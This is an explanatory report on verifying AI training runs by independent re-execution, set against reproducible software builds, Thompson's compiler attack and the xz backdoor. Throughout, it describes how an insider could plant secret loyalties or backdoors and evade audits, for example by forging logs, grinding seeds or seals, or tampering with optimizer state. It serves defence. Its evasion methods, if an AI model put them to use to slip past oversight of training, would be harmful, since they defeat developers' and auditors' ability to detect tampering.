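# Independent re-execution of AI training runs as a check on the original trainers

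## What re-running a training run can check

Independent re-execution checks how a team trained an AI model. The original team hands over the data, code and settings it says it used. A second team repeats all or part of the training and compares the result with the model the original team delivered. Agreement supports the original team's account. If the results differ by more than honest repeat runs would, the account is false or incomplete.

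Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, written at Germany's federal office for information security, observed that one generally cannot reliably infer from a trained network what happened during its training. Ordinary software is easier to check, because with some care anyone can rebuild a program from its published source code and compare the result bit by bit with the distributed version. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, conclude that outsiders do not yet have a practical way to do the same for large language models, even when the developer publishes the weights, the data and the whole training pipeline.

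### The steps of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model with 1.61 billion of them. Training starts with weights that are usually random, which a generator produces from a number called the seed. The training program then takes a batch of text and has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). A formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. From the loss, the program computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An update rule, called the optimizer, uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly. This completes one step, and a training run is a long sequence of steps, each with a new batch.

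Berghoff writes the step as a function that takes *n* weights and a batch of *b* data items and returns *n* new weights:

T : ℝⁿ × Dᵇ → ℝⁿ

He allows that T may also depend on settings and random numbers. Common optimizers add a further dependence. AdamW, for instance, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so the same weights and the same batch lead to a different next step if those averages differ. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, therefore write the step as

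(Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) → Sᵢ

where xᵢ is the batch and Sᵢ is the full training state: the weights, both AdamW averages, the state of the random generator, the position in the schedule that sets the size of the updates, the step counters, and the place reached in the data. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment, is enough for someone who wants to use the model. It is not enough for someone who wants to continue the training exactly as the original team did.

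Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. Post-training stages then shape the model's behaviour through methods such as fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text, a scoring procedure rates it, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so a second team can examine one stage without examining the others.

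### The claim under test

The second team tests one claim, that the declared inputs produced this checkpoint. The declared inputs are everything the original team says went into the run: the data and its order, the code and settings, the random seeds, and the starting weights.

Berghoff describes a training run as a chain of steps. The training step T turns the starting network f₀ and the first batch D₁ into f₁ = T(f₀, D₁), then turns f₁ and the next batch into f₂, and so on to the delivered network fₖ. If T always returns the same output for the same input, then f₀ and the list of which data items went into which batch completely determine fₖ. Berghoff concludes that an original team that names the wrong data or the wrong method cannot pass a complete repeat of the run. His argument assumes that T is deterministic, which is not ordinarily true of large training runs.

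The claim can be false in many ways. Xia and colleagues, who study clients that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model, list seven families of attack, though they do not demonstrate all of them in live runs. Some mainly save the provider money, by skipping steps, shrinking batches or substituting a cheaper base model, and are of little use for planting a hidden behaviour. The families that matter for that purpose are undeclared data, tampered gradients, manipulated randomness and a history rewritten after the fact.

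Re-running a training run does not show whether its inputs were good. If the original team declares a dataset that contains poisoned documents, an honest re-run trains on the same documents and produces the same checkpoint. Berghoff states that his procedure shows only which data the original team used, and Xia and colleagues put harmful but declared data outside their scope. The check still has some value against poisoning, because an insider who expects a re-run has to put the harmful material in the declared inputs, where colleagues and automated filters might find it. Zingg and colleagues think the chance of finding it is small because there is so much training data to inspect.

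### The insider

Zingg and colleagues define a malicious insider as a member of the developing organisation who has privileged access to parts of the training pipeline, such as the data, code or weights. The organisation as a whole is honest, and the insider has to get past its code reviews, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests. The adversary considered here can also write the logs, so the loss curve, the list of batches and the checkpoint dates may all be invented. Xia and colleagues make the same assumption about their provider and warn that a plausible loss curve does not establish that the provider followed the agreed procedure.

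That assumption weakens a reassurance in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties. The report gives low priority to attacks that prune weights or add noise to them, partly because comparing the model with logged checkpoints would reveal such damage as a jump in the loss. This is reasonable when the damage is crude and the logs are honest, but it gives little reassurance against someone who controls both the weights and the log.

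Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. The potential attackers include recruits of foreign intelligence services and employees with ideological motives or grievances. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need, and the junior engineers who handle training pipelines every day. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar threat, in which an insider corrupts the training code or data for later models and the effects compound from one generation to the next. Re-execution is a less reliable check when the insider is an executive, because Xia and colleagues assume that the provider and the auditor do not collude, and a second team that reports to the insider comes close to breaking that assumption.

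The most concerning hidden behaviour is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state or an executive of the company that built the model. Here the term covers only dispositions that someone deliberately and covertly trained into the model, not accidental biases. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, such loyalties range from a fixed action on a narrow trigger to a model that uses judgement about when and how to help its principal. Kwon and colleagues report that tests of behaviour alone have missed loyalties planted in open-weight models. A second team that repeats the training can check whether the declared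 inputs produce the delivered weights, without having to guess the principal or find the trigger. An undeclared intervention large enough to matter should leave a difference between the reproduced weights and the delivered ones.

### Full retraining, spot checks and single stages

In a **full retraining**, the second team starts from the declared starting weights, runs every step and compares its final checkpoint with the delivered one. Berghoff calls this complete verification and considers it the only way to reach certainty. If training repeats exactly, the second team only has to check whether the two files are identical. Otherwise, two runs of the same procedure end at different weights, and the team has to compare how the two models behave, which is much weaker evidence. Full retraining does not rely on anything the original team saved midway, but it takes about as much computation as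 the original run. Zingg and colleagues note that very few organisations could afford that for a large model.

A **spot check** is cheaper, and it depends on records from the middle of the run. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. The original team divides its run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment it saves the weights and optimizer state at the start, the list of batches, and the weights at the end, and it fixes these records so that later edits would show. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the second team will replay. For each of them the second team restores the recorded start, runs the steps again on the recorded batches, and computes roughly this ratio:

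(distance from the replayed end weights to the recorded end weights) ÷ (distance the weights moved during the segment)

The division matters because weights may move very little over a short segment, so a gap that looks tiny in absolute terms can equal most of that movement. A small ratio shows that the recorded end follows from the recorded start, but not that the start was sound, and the segments outside the draw remain untested. Berghoff points out that replaying every segment would amount to checking the whole run, and one party need not do all of it. Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B on this idea. Outsiders each replay single steps, and with enough outsiders the replays would cover all of pretraining.

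The second team can also **repeat one stage**. It takes a base checkpoint as given, reruns the fine-tuning or another later stage, and compares the outcome with what the original team delivered from that stage. In the setting Xia and colleagues study, the client and provider agree in advance on a hash of the base model (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes). The auditor then spot-checks the fine-tuning, so a stage repeat can itself be partial. If the outcomes match, the second team learns what the stage did to the base model, but it has not examined anything already present in that model.

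There is a good argument for giving post-training this attention. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne reason that an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. They also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than pretraining data.

### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

All of these comparisons are easier when an honest repeat gives exactly the same numbers. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A computation is *deterministic* if it returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is *bitwise reproducible* if it also returns exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as an ordinary processor and a graphics chip, or two models of graphics chip. A run can be deterministic on one machine and still give different results from an identical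 run on another, because different hardware adds numbers in different orders and rounding makes the result depend on the order.

The *Reproducibility* page for PyTorch, a widely used training framework, describes settings that limit variation between runs on one platform and release. It does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) similarly says that careful settings can make training repeatable on a given platform and release, but that results generally don't match exactly across different graphics chip designs or framework versions.

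A second team inside the same company could use the same type of machine and the same software, so determinism would be enough for an exact comparison. An outside auditor with different hardware needs bitwise reproducibility, or else has to decide how large a difference to accept as noise. The in-house check is easier, but it can't detect an insider's changes to the shared software, because both teams run the altered code and their results match.

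### Replicable runs at frontier developers

Banerjee and Aarne discuss replicable training as part of keeping a model's weights free from tampering. For a model already in service, they recommend periodically comparing its hash with a reference hash. They consider verification during training significantly harder, because the weights change so often that no stable reference exists. They see developing deterministic, replicable training runs that someone can audit independently as one promising direction, and add that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. The report does not design such an audit and calls for further research.

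Their other proposal for this stage is a full audit trail, with a snapshot at every step that might hold the weights before and after the update, the gradients, the optimizer state, the seeds and the batch. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. Replay reduces the storage needed, because a second team can recompute the steps between occasional snapshots. The OPEN-1B release includes a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

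OPEN-1B is far smaller than a frontier model, and Zingg and colleagues judge that the methods behind it are not yet efficient enough for frontier runs. Their judgement concerns verification by outsiders, but a frontier developer could have a separate internal team repeat some of its training without publishing anything. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether any developer does this. A lack of public reports would be poor evidence either way. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to report their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, arguing that a public description could guide a malicious insider.

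## Reproducible software builds as the precedent

Linux distributions already run a similar public check on tens of thousands of software packages. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary that a computer can run, in a process called a build. Most users install the finished binary, so someone who tampers with the build can add code that never appears in the source. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that grew out of the Linux distribution Debian, tries to expose such tampering by having several parties rebuild the same source and compare results.

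### How a rebuild works

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified outputs. The source is usually an archive or one exact revision from a version-control system. The environment includes the compiler and libraries, their versions, and any options or system variables that affect the build. The distributor declares which outputs have to match, including the program but normally not the build log.

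When Debian's machines build a package, they also record the build environment in a small file. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, describes how a rebuilder recreates that environment, builds the package again from source, and compares the result with the package on Debian's download server. Comparing hashes is enough, so nobody has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

The rebuilders also need to be independent of Debian's own machines, or one intruder could corrupt both builds. Levsen counted five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asks others to set up more, so that users do not have to trust him alone.

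Debian's older test system, which dates from 2015, builds each package twice under different conditions and checks whether the results match. The newer service, which started in 2024, tries to recreate the packages that Debian actually distributes. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), rebuilding can reveal a compromised build system only when the result is compared with the distributed package. The same distinction applies to training. A team that runs its code twice and gets the same weights has shown that the code is deterministic, but the delivered checkpoint may not have come from that code.

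### Why honest rebuilds differed

According to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*, a page of guidance for developers, dates cause more mismatches than anything else. Many tools write the current date and time into their output, so even untampered builds differ if they run a minute apart. Reproducible Builds (2015) specified a variable, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, that gives every tool a fixed time to use instead of the clock. Where developers can't change a tool, they can remove the date from its output, or intercept its requests for the time and return a fixed time. The second method fails if the build depends on measuring elapsed time.

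File order is another common cause of differing builds. Two machines may list the files in the same directory in different orders, and a tool that packs them in the order listed will produce different archives. The usual fix is to sort the list first. Developers find the tools that need this fix by using disorderfs, a file system that deliberately varies the order in which it lists files.

Build paths can make rebuilt binaries differ from the original because compilers often write the path of the working directory into the binary to help with debugging. Developers can have the compiler substitute a fixed path, or the rebuilder can use the same path as the original build.

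None of these differences is dangerous in itself. But GNU's *Reproducible Builds* notes that checking whether a difference is harmless can take considerable work, and Levsen remarks that there might be backdoors among the mismatches. Removing the harmless differences makes any remaining mismatch worth investigating. Debian's contributors have fixed 4,347 bugs of this kind in about twelve years.

A rebuild can also fail because its inputs have disappeared. In a study that the Reproducible Builds project summarised in July 2026, Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the distributor F-Droid had previously confirmed as reproducible. They built 83%, and 94% of those still matched exactly. Missing dependencies, the outside components that an app needs, accounted for 76% of the failures. Someone therefore has to keep copies of the inputs, not just a record of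 their names.

### Current figures and policy

Levsen reported in May 2026 that in forky, the coming Debian 14 release, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors and 98.3% of processor-independent packages rebuilt identically. SUSE, which sells a commercial Linux distribution, made reproducibility an official goal for version 16 of its server product. Reproducible Builds (2025) relayed a developer's count that 99.5% of the product's 3,319 source packages had reproducible builds.

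Debian's policy used to be that packages should build reproducibly, but in May Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the testing branch, which becomes the next release, if rebuilders cannot reproduce them. It also blocks existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Levsen adds that the release team can grant exceptions and does not yet remove older packages for failing the check. The Apache Software Foundation requires projects that build and sign releases on automated servers to make their builds reproducible and have each release independently rebuilt.

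Python packages have a much worse record, which matters here because most AI training code is written in Python. In another study from the July report, Dietrich and colleagues examined 12,180 popular releases from the main Python package index. They used two automated rebuilding tools, and only 15.4% of rebuilds with one and 19.1% with the other were byte-for-byte identical to the published packages. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be unimportant. It established equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source matched.

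### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the compiler. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how an attacker could exploit that assumption by making two additions to a C compiler that was itself written in C.

The first addition makes the compiler recognise the source code of the Unix login program and compile it so that it also accepts a password known to the attacker. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice this. The second addition makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both additions into the new binary. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the resulting binary as the official compiler, and then restores the original source. Whenever someone compiles the clean source with the installed compiler, the new compiler also contains both additions. The login program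 therefore stays compromised even though its source code and the compiler's are both clean.

Ordinary rebuilding misses this attack if every rebuilder uses the infected compiler, because they all get the same infected binary. Henry Spencer suggested a way round the problem in 1998. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper he first published in 2005, worked the idea out and demonstrated it. Call the suspect compiler binary A, its claimed source code s, and a second, separately developed compiler T. The procedure has four steps:

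1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build repeats exactly, but an infected compiler can pass.
2. Compile s with T. The resulting binary, X, will normally have different bits from A, because T translates code in its own way. If s really is the source of A, however, X will behave as A does.
3. Compile s again, this time with X. Since X should translate code exactly as A does, the output should be A itself.
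4. Compare that output with A, bit by bit.

If they are identical, s accurately represents A. The suspect compiler takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot insert anything. T may contain backdoors, as long as none affects this particular compilation in the same way. Such a backdoor is much less likely if different people wrote T, preferably years earlier. T may be slow and run on a different processor, but it must interpret the source as A does, and the compiler that s describes must be deterministic.

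Wheeler tried this on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler, and at first the results did not match. He traced the difference to a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers and to how it stored the constant 0.0. The constant needed ten bytes, but tcc set aside twelve and left arbitrary data in the other two. The hashes matched after he fixed both problems. His doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), added a formal proof and demonstrations on GCC and on a deliberately corrupted compiler.

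### The xz backdoor

Wheeler's method shows only that source and binary correspond. If the source contains a backdoor, the binary will too. An attack on xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux, demonstrated this limitation in March 2024. Malka (2025) recounts in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that a maintainer using the name Jia Tan had spent three years working towards inserting the backdoor. It allowed an attacker to run code remotely on affected machines that had the login service SSH installed. Andres Freund, a database developer, found it through diligence and perhaps luck.

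The attacker put one necessary part of the backdoor in the archives that the xz project released, but not in the public code repository. Distributions built their packages from those archives. An independent rebuilder would have started from the same archive and produced the same backdoored binary, so the hashes would have matched. Rebuilding would have caught an intruder who altered the binary on a distribution's build server, but this attacker had changed the declared source.

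Malka nevertheless argues that reproducible builds could have exposed the attack. One way is to build the program twice, once from the release archive and once from the repository. If untampered copies of the two give identical binaries, a difference is a reason to investigate. Other developers compare the sources directly. Reproducible Builds (2024) describes whatsrc.org, a project that started in response to xz and soon indexed almost 250,000 source archives. It showed, for example, that several distributions used the same source for the command-line program zsh 5.9, but this source did not match the program's repository. Such differences can be innocent, so somebody still has to examine them.

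If attackers had to put everything in the public repository, more people would see it, but they might not notice the malicious part. In *New supply-chain security tool*, a mailing-list discussion of the case, Adrian attached the malicious xz file, which was ordinary readable source. He asked whether the others could find the malicious part without help, and whether they would have found it without knowing it was there.

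### From builds to training runs

The parts of a software build correspond fairly closely to the parts of a training run:

| Software build | Training run |
|---|---|
| Source code | Data, data order, training code and settings |
| Compiler | Training framework, such as PyTorch |
| Build environment | Software versions and type of hardware |
| Fixed date used instead of the clock | Declared random seed |
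| Binary | Checkpoint |
| Independent rebuilder | Second team |

Attacks on software builds also have counterparts in AI training. An altered training framework could act like Thompson's compiler, changing both teams' models while their data and code look clean. Colleagues may review a dataset as readable documents, but the training program usually reads a processed file in which numbers stand for the tokens. In a close counterpart to the xz attack, an insider could alter the processed file and leave the documents unchanged. If the second team trains on that file, it will reproduce the altered model. To catch the change, the second team has to process the reviewed documents again and compare the result with the original processed file before training.

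The first big difference is cost. A June 2026 status page from Debian listed seven active build machines for ordinary PC processors, and the longest build took 13 hours. Levsen added six machines to the rebuilding service in 2025, each with 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, according to Reproducible Builds' *2025-09* (2025). Volunteers can get hardware on this scale, rebuild everything, and try again when something fails to match. Few organisations could repeat a frontier training run even once, and finding the cause of a mismatch might take several attempts.

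People can also read source code, at least in principle. Wheeler argues that a match makes the source worth reading, because nothing is hidden in the binary that isn't in the source. Nobody can read trillions of tokens of training data, and the xz case shows that attackers can hide things even in a short file. A second team can still review the training code and settings, which are far smaller, so a match gives more assurance about them than about the data.

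The remaining difference is arithmetic. Most builds manipulate text and whole numbers, where every correct calculation gives the same answer. Training uses floating-point numbers, which computers round, so honest trainers can get different results on different machines. Rounding differences change the weights and influence every later step, so no one can remove them at the end the way a developer can delete a date from a binary without affecting what the program does.

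This also limits what a second team can borrow from Wheeler. His trusted compiler may at first produce a binary with different bits, because the second compilation brings them back into agreement. Training has no equivalent step, since a checkpoint cannot be used to regenerate itself, so two correct frameworks that round differently will generally end with different weights. A second team that dismisses small differences as harmless takes a risk that Wheeler recognised. He considered accepting some differences between binaries, such as embedded timestamps, but warned that it is extremely difficult to show that they do not affect behaviour when an adversary may have put them there.

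## What must be recorded and sealed before the check

A spot check of a training run starts partway through the run, so the original team has to save everything that the next step depends on. A software rebuild needs no such intermediate records because it starts from the source code. The original team also has to seal its records before it learns which segments the second team will replay. Otherwise, an insider who writes the logs could correct the records for those segments and leave the rest false.

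### Why the weights are not enough

In the step (Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) → Sᵢ, the weights are only part of the full training state S. AdamW's two running averages show what goes wrong when the rest is missing. For a weight *w* with gradient *g*, call the average of the gradients *m* and the average of their squares *v*. With the settings that Donaghy and colleagues used for OPEN-1B, and leaving out two small terms, each step computes

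m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / √v̂

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. At step *t*, m̂ is *m* divided by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v̂ is *v* divided by 1 − 0.95ᵗ. These divisions correct for the averages starting at zero and hardly matter after about the first hundred steps.

If the second team has only the weights from step 40,000, it has to start both averages at zero. Its first update then moves each weight by η × 0.1/√0.05, or about 0.45η, regardless of the gradient's size. If the team has also lost the step count and restarts it at 1, each weight moves by a full η. In the original run, *m* averaged the gradients of many batches, which partly cancel, so most weights would have moved by other, often much smaller, amounts. The replay therefore differs from the original record at the first step, even if that record is honest.

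A replay also needs the learning rate, the random state and the place in the data. OPEN-1B's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, so a replay of the last segment at the peak rate would make updates about ten times too large. Some runs use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, and a replay with a different random state would switch off different parts. If the place in the data is missing, the replay trains on the wrong text.

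An insider could also hide a change in an unsealed optimizer memory. Because *m* carries past gradients forward, the insider could add a push to it at a checkpoint, and later steps that look ordinary would apply that push to the weights. Xia and colleagues altered *m* in one copy of an honest record and the data position in another, then recomputed the hashes so that each copy looked consistent. Their audit rejected both.

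Checkpoints also need to be saved at the precision the run used. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a way to shrink saved model weights 16-fold and optimizer memory 2-fold, partly by quantization, which stores numbers more coarsely. That may be good enough for recovering from a crash, but a replay that starts from rounded numbers won't repeat the original steps exactly unless the original run also continued from them.

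### The training record

Berghoff would record the network design, the training method and a hash of every data item for a run that a second team will spot-check. He would also record each checkpoint's step number and weights, a list of the items used before the next checkpoint, and any random state that a replay needs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also includes the random seeds and, where they affect the result, software and hardware details.

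The data hashes have to cover the text itself. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a ledger for training runs, computes the dataset's fingerprint from a list of document identifiers. Unless those identifiers depend on the documents' contents, an insider could replace a document's text without changing the fingerprint.

Xia and colleagues write a short record for every training step, containing hashes of the batch, the agreed specification, and the state before and after the step. They found that a provider could swap the base model unnoticed if the record left out the specification's hash, train on undeclared batches if it left out the batch hash, and forge a checkpoint in the last stretch of the run if it left out the checkpoint hash.

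The second team must be able to produce the delivered model from the last recorded checkpoint. If the original team rounds the weights to a lower-precision format before delivery, the second team should repeat that conversion from the same checkpoint.

### Hashes, hash chains and Merkle trees

A file's hash has a fixed length, often 256 bits, whatever the file's size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A team that publishes a checkpoint's hash therefore commits itself to that checkpoint without revealing it. An outsider could uncover a short record by hashing likely guesses until one matched, so Xia and colleagues add a secret random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it.

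A hash chain fixes the order of the records. If *r* stands for a record and H for the hash function, the chain computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Each hash depends on all the records before it, so anyone who edits record 500 changes every hash from 500 onwards. The latest hash is enough to expose the edit if someone else already holds a copy of it.

The second team may have to recompute a long stretch of a chain to check one record against it. A Merkle tree greatly reduces this work. With eight records, the original team hashes each one, then hashes the results in neighbouring pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that record 3 belongs to the tree, the team hands over the record, the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The second team hashes record 3, combines the result with the other hashes in turn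 to recompute the root, and compares it with the published one. Three extra hashes are enough for eight records, and 17 would be enough for the 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B. The published root stays the same size however long the log grows, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out, although someone still has to store the log.

A fabricated record can be hashed like any other, and only a replay can expose it. Hashes also show only whether two sets of weights are identical. If an honest replay differs from the record by one bit in one weight, the hashes will be unrelated and will not show how small the difference is. A second team that has to accept small differences therefore needs the recorded weights themselves.

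### The order of events

Xia and colleagues arrange their audit so that the provider never knows which steps the auditor will check while it can still change the record. Applied to an original team and a second team, the order is:

1. The original team fixes the specification.
2. It trains, and commits to its records as it goes.
3. It seals the complete record by handing over the final hash of the chain, the Merkle root and the hash of the final weights.
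4. Only then does someone draw the segments at random, and the second team replays them.

If the specification were written after training, the original team could choose one to fit the weights it already had. Choi and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a trainer declares the finished weights as the starting weights and claims to have taken no training steps. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outside training providers, therefore requires the model's owner to publish the starting model, the dataset, the training rules, the number of steps and the interval between replay points before the provider starts. But developers seldom know the right settings without experimenting. *SciCheck* lets them experiment freely, provided that they post a full specification before any run they want checked, and it keeps the rejected attempts on the ledger. This should suit pretraining, where developers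 try out settings in small runs before the large one.

Committing to records during the run limits what the insider can invent. Someone who writes the whole log afterwards already knows the final weights and has plenty of time to construct a history that leads to them. If the second team receives a hash every hour, the early records are fixed before the later ones exist. But Berghoff warns that an insider could run many extra steps in a segment, with a large amount of poisoned data, and report a normal number, and that only replaying that segment can establish the true number. Hourly hashes might reveal the extra time, unless the insider ran the extra steps on other machines.

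The records must be sealed before the segments to be checked are drawn, because otherwise an insider could hide a false record. Suppose the insider learns that the second team will replay segment 412, whose record is false. The insider can rerun that segment honestly and record the new result as its end state. That end state won't match the start of segment 413, but nobody will check that boundary.

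The random numbers for the draw must be generated after the seal is made. Xia and colleagues' reference design takes them from drand, a public service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. The auditor waits for the first number after the seal and hashes it together with the end of the chain to get the seed for the draw. This fails if the insider can prepare several seals and submit one after seeing the number. Changing a single salt produces a new seal and therefore a new draw. If the tampering has a one in 20 chance of escaping a draw, 100 alternative seals give the insider a 99% chance of finding one that lets it escape. The auditor must therefore accept only one seal, and the rule for choosing the public number must be fixed in advance. The main prototype that Xia and colleagues tested drew its random numbers locally after sealing. An in-house second team could do the same, but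 outsiders would have to trust the team not to choose convenient segments.

### Who should hold the sealed record

Hashes give little protection if the original team keeps the only copy, because an insider can rewrite the log and recompute the whole chain. Berghoff requires a digital signature on the root. That stops outsiders from replacing it, but an insider with access to the signing key could sign a second version. The second team, or an outside party, should therefore receive each hash as the run produces it and keep the first version.

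Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, put part of this protection on the training machines. At every update, their software adds fingerprints of the weights, optimizer memory and batch to a signed, append-only chain. On a model with about two billion parameters, it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. They assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter the small signing program, which runs on the trainer's own computers behind deliberately obscured code. An insider who controls those computers has a strong motive to attack that program, so sending the hashes elsewhere is still worthwhile.

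The checkpoints can stay with the original team, since the second team can use their hashes to detect any change. The second team cannot recover a deleted file from its hash, however, and if a missing file only excused a segment from the check, an insider could avoid detection by deleting the incriminating files. Xia and colleagues count missing records as a failed audit, but treat a fault in the auditor's equipment as inconclusive. Write-once storage, or copies outside the original team's control, would reduce the number of audits that fail because files were lost by accident.

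### Seeds and data order

A second team could replay every step correctly and still miss a manipulation in the choice of seed. The seed fixes the starting weights and the data order, so an insider who can try many seeds can select among outcomes. Choi and colleagues describe known attacks in which a trainer picks starting weights close to a target, or arranges the data so that the updates push the weights in a chosen direction. Their remedy is to compute the seed *s* from the data:

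s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The *d*s are the data items, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks in order to run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of one document changes the entire order.

A trainer who freely chooses *r* can still pick from about 4.3 billion possible data orders, and can compare them without doing any training. Suppose an insider wants four particular documents to fall in the last 1% of the data. A random order does this with a probability of 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, so about 43 values of *r* would work. Late placement could be useful because the trace a training example leaves in a model is strongest just after training on it and then fades, as Choi and colleagues found.

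It would be safer for the second team or a public random service to supply *r* after the original team has committed to the dataset. If the insider knew *r* first, they could alter a few characters in the data to produce a new order and restart the search. The original team should also register every run it starts. Otherwise, it could train several models with properly assigned seeds and submit the one it preferred. Donaghy and colleagues used the single seed 42, a common choice among programmers. Using a conventional seed leaves less room for a search over seeds, but it doesn't prevent a search over small changes to the data.

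Even with a fixed seed, the order of the training data may depend on the hardware. Usually, each machine shuffles and reads its own share of the data, so a run on 48 chips and a replay on one would form different batches. OPEN-1B avoids this by defining a single sequence of text windows before dividing the work. Random generators based on the seed choose which source supplies the next document and shuffle the files and documents within each source. The program then joins the documents and cuts them into windows of 4,097 tokens. For most of the run, each step used the next 1,152 windows. With 48 chips, the first chip takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on, for a total of 24, while a single chip would take all 1,152. The run's place in the data then fits in a small record containing the number of documents read from each source, the state of the generator that picks the sources, and the leftover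 text that has not yet filled a window.

### Restarts, skipped batches and manual changes

Few long runs finish without interruption. Engineering problems forced Donaghy and colleagues to restart OPEN-1B's training from saved checkpoints, and the run took seven stretches to finish. After each restart, the program repeated some steps it had already done, and the team compared the hashes to confirm that the run had resumed correctly. This comparison matters for security because an insider could easily load different weights during a restart.

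The original team can return to an earlier checkpoint and still keep a complete chain of records. It adds an entry stating that training resumes from, say, step 30,000, with the hash of that state, and leaves the abandoned steps in the log. If the team deleted those steps, an insider could keep restarting until a run turned out as they wanted and then present it as the only attempt.

Developers also intervene when the loss or the gradient suddenly jumps. OPEN-1B had a written rule for this: if the overall size of the gradient exceeded 5, the program skipped five updates. The rule took effect at steps 1,782 and 43,737, skipping ten updates in all. A second team that has the rule can apply it in the replay and should skip the same updates.

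When an engineer decides on the spot to lower the learning rate or discard a batch, the second team has no rule from which to reproduce the change. It needs a log entry giving the step, the exact change to the settings, code or data, and the person who made it. The original team has to commit to that entry before training continues. Otherwise an honest intervention looks like tampering, and an insider could later explain away a real mismatch as a forgotten repair. A replay can confirm that the team made the logged change, but human reviewers have to judge whether there was a good reason for it. Requiring a second person to approve the change at the time would make it riskier to give a false reason.

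### Storage

A common checkpoint format uses 12 bytes per parameter, with four for the weight and four for each of AdamW's two averages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore gives about 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. In the same format, a model with one trillion parameters needs 12 TB per checkpoint, or 12 PB for 1,000 checkpoints. OPEN-1B stores each weight in two bytes, so it needs 10 bytes per parameter, or about 16 GB per checkpoint. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, its whole run takes roughly 13 TB.

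Writing the files also takes time. According to the same guide, saving a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint pauses training for 30 to 60 seconds, or for under a second if the program copies the state and writes it in the background. A trillion-parameter checkpoint would take 7 to 14 minutes at the same writing speed, though a larger cluster could write more in parallel. Background writing works only if each write finishes before the next one starts. *LayerCheck* (2026) tested saving a checkpoint at every step and found that training stalls once the write takes longer than the step. If a trillion-parameter run had as many steps as OPEN-1B, saving a checkpoint at every step would need almost 1,000 PB of storage.

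Trainers can avoid most of this by saving a hash at every step and a full checkpoint only occasionally. But hashing took about six seconds per step for OPEN-1B, or 21% of the running time on the full cluster, because the program first had to copy the data off the graphics chips. Donaghy and colleagues expect hashing on the chips themselves to remove nearly all of that delay. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 1%, but they trained only a small set of added weights, whose checkpoint took up about 61 MB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

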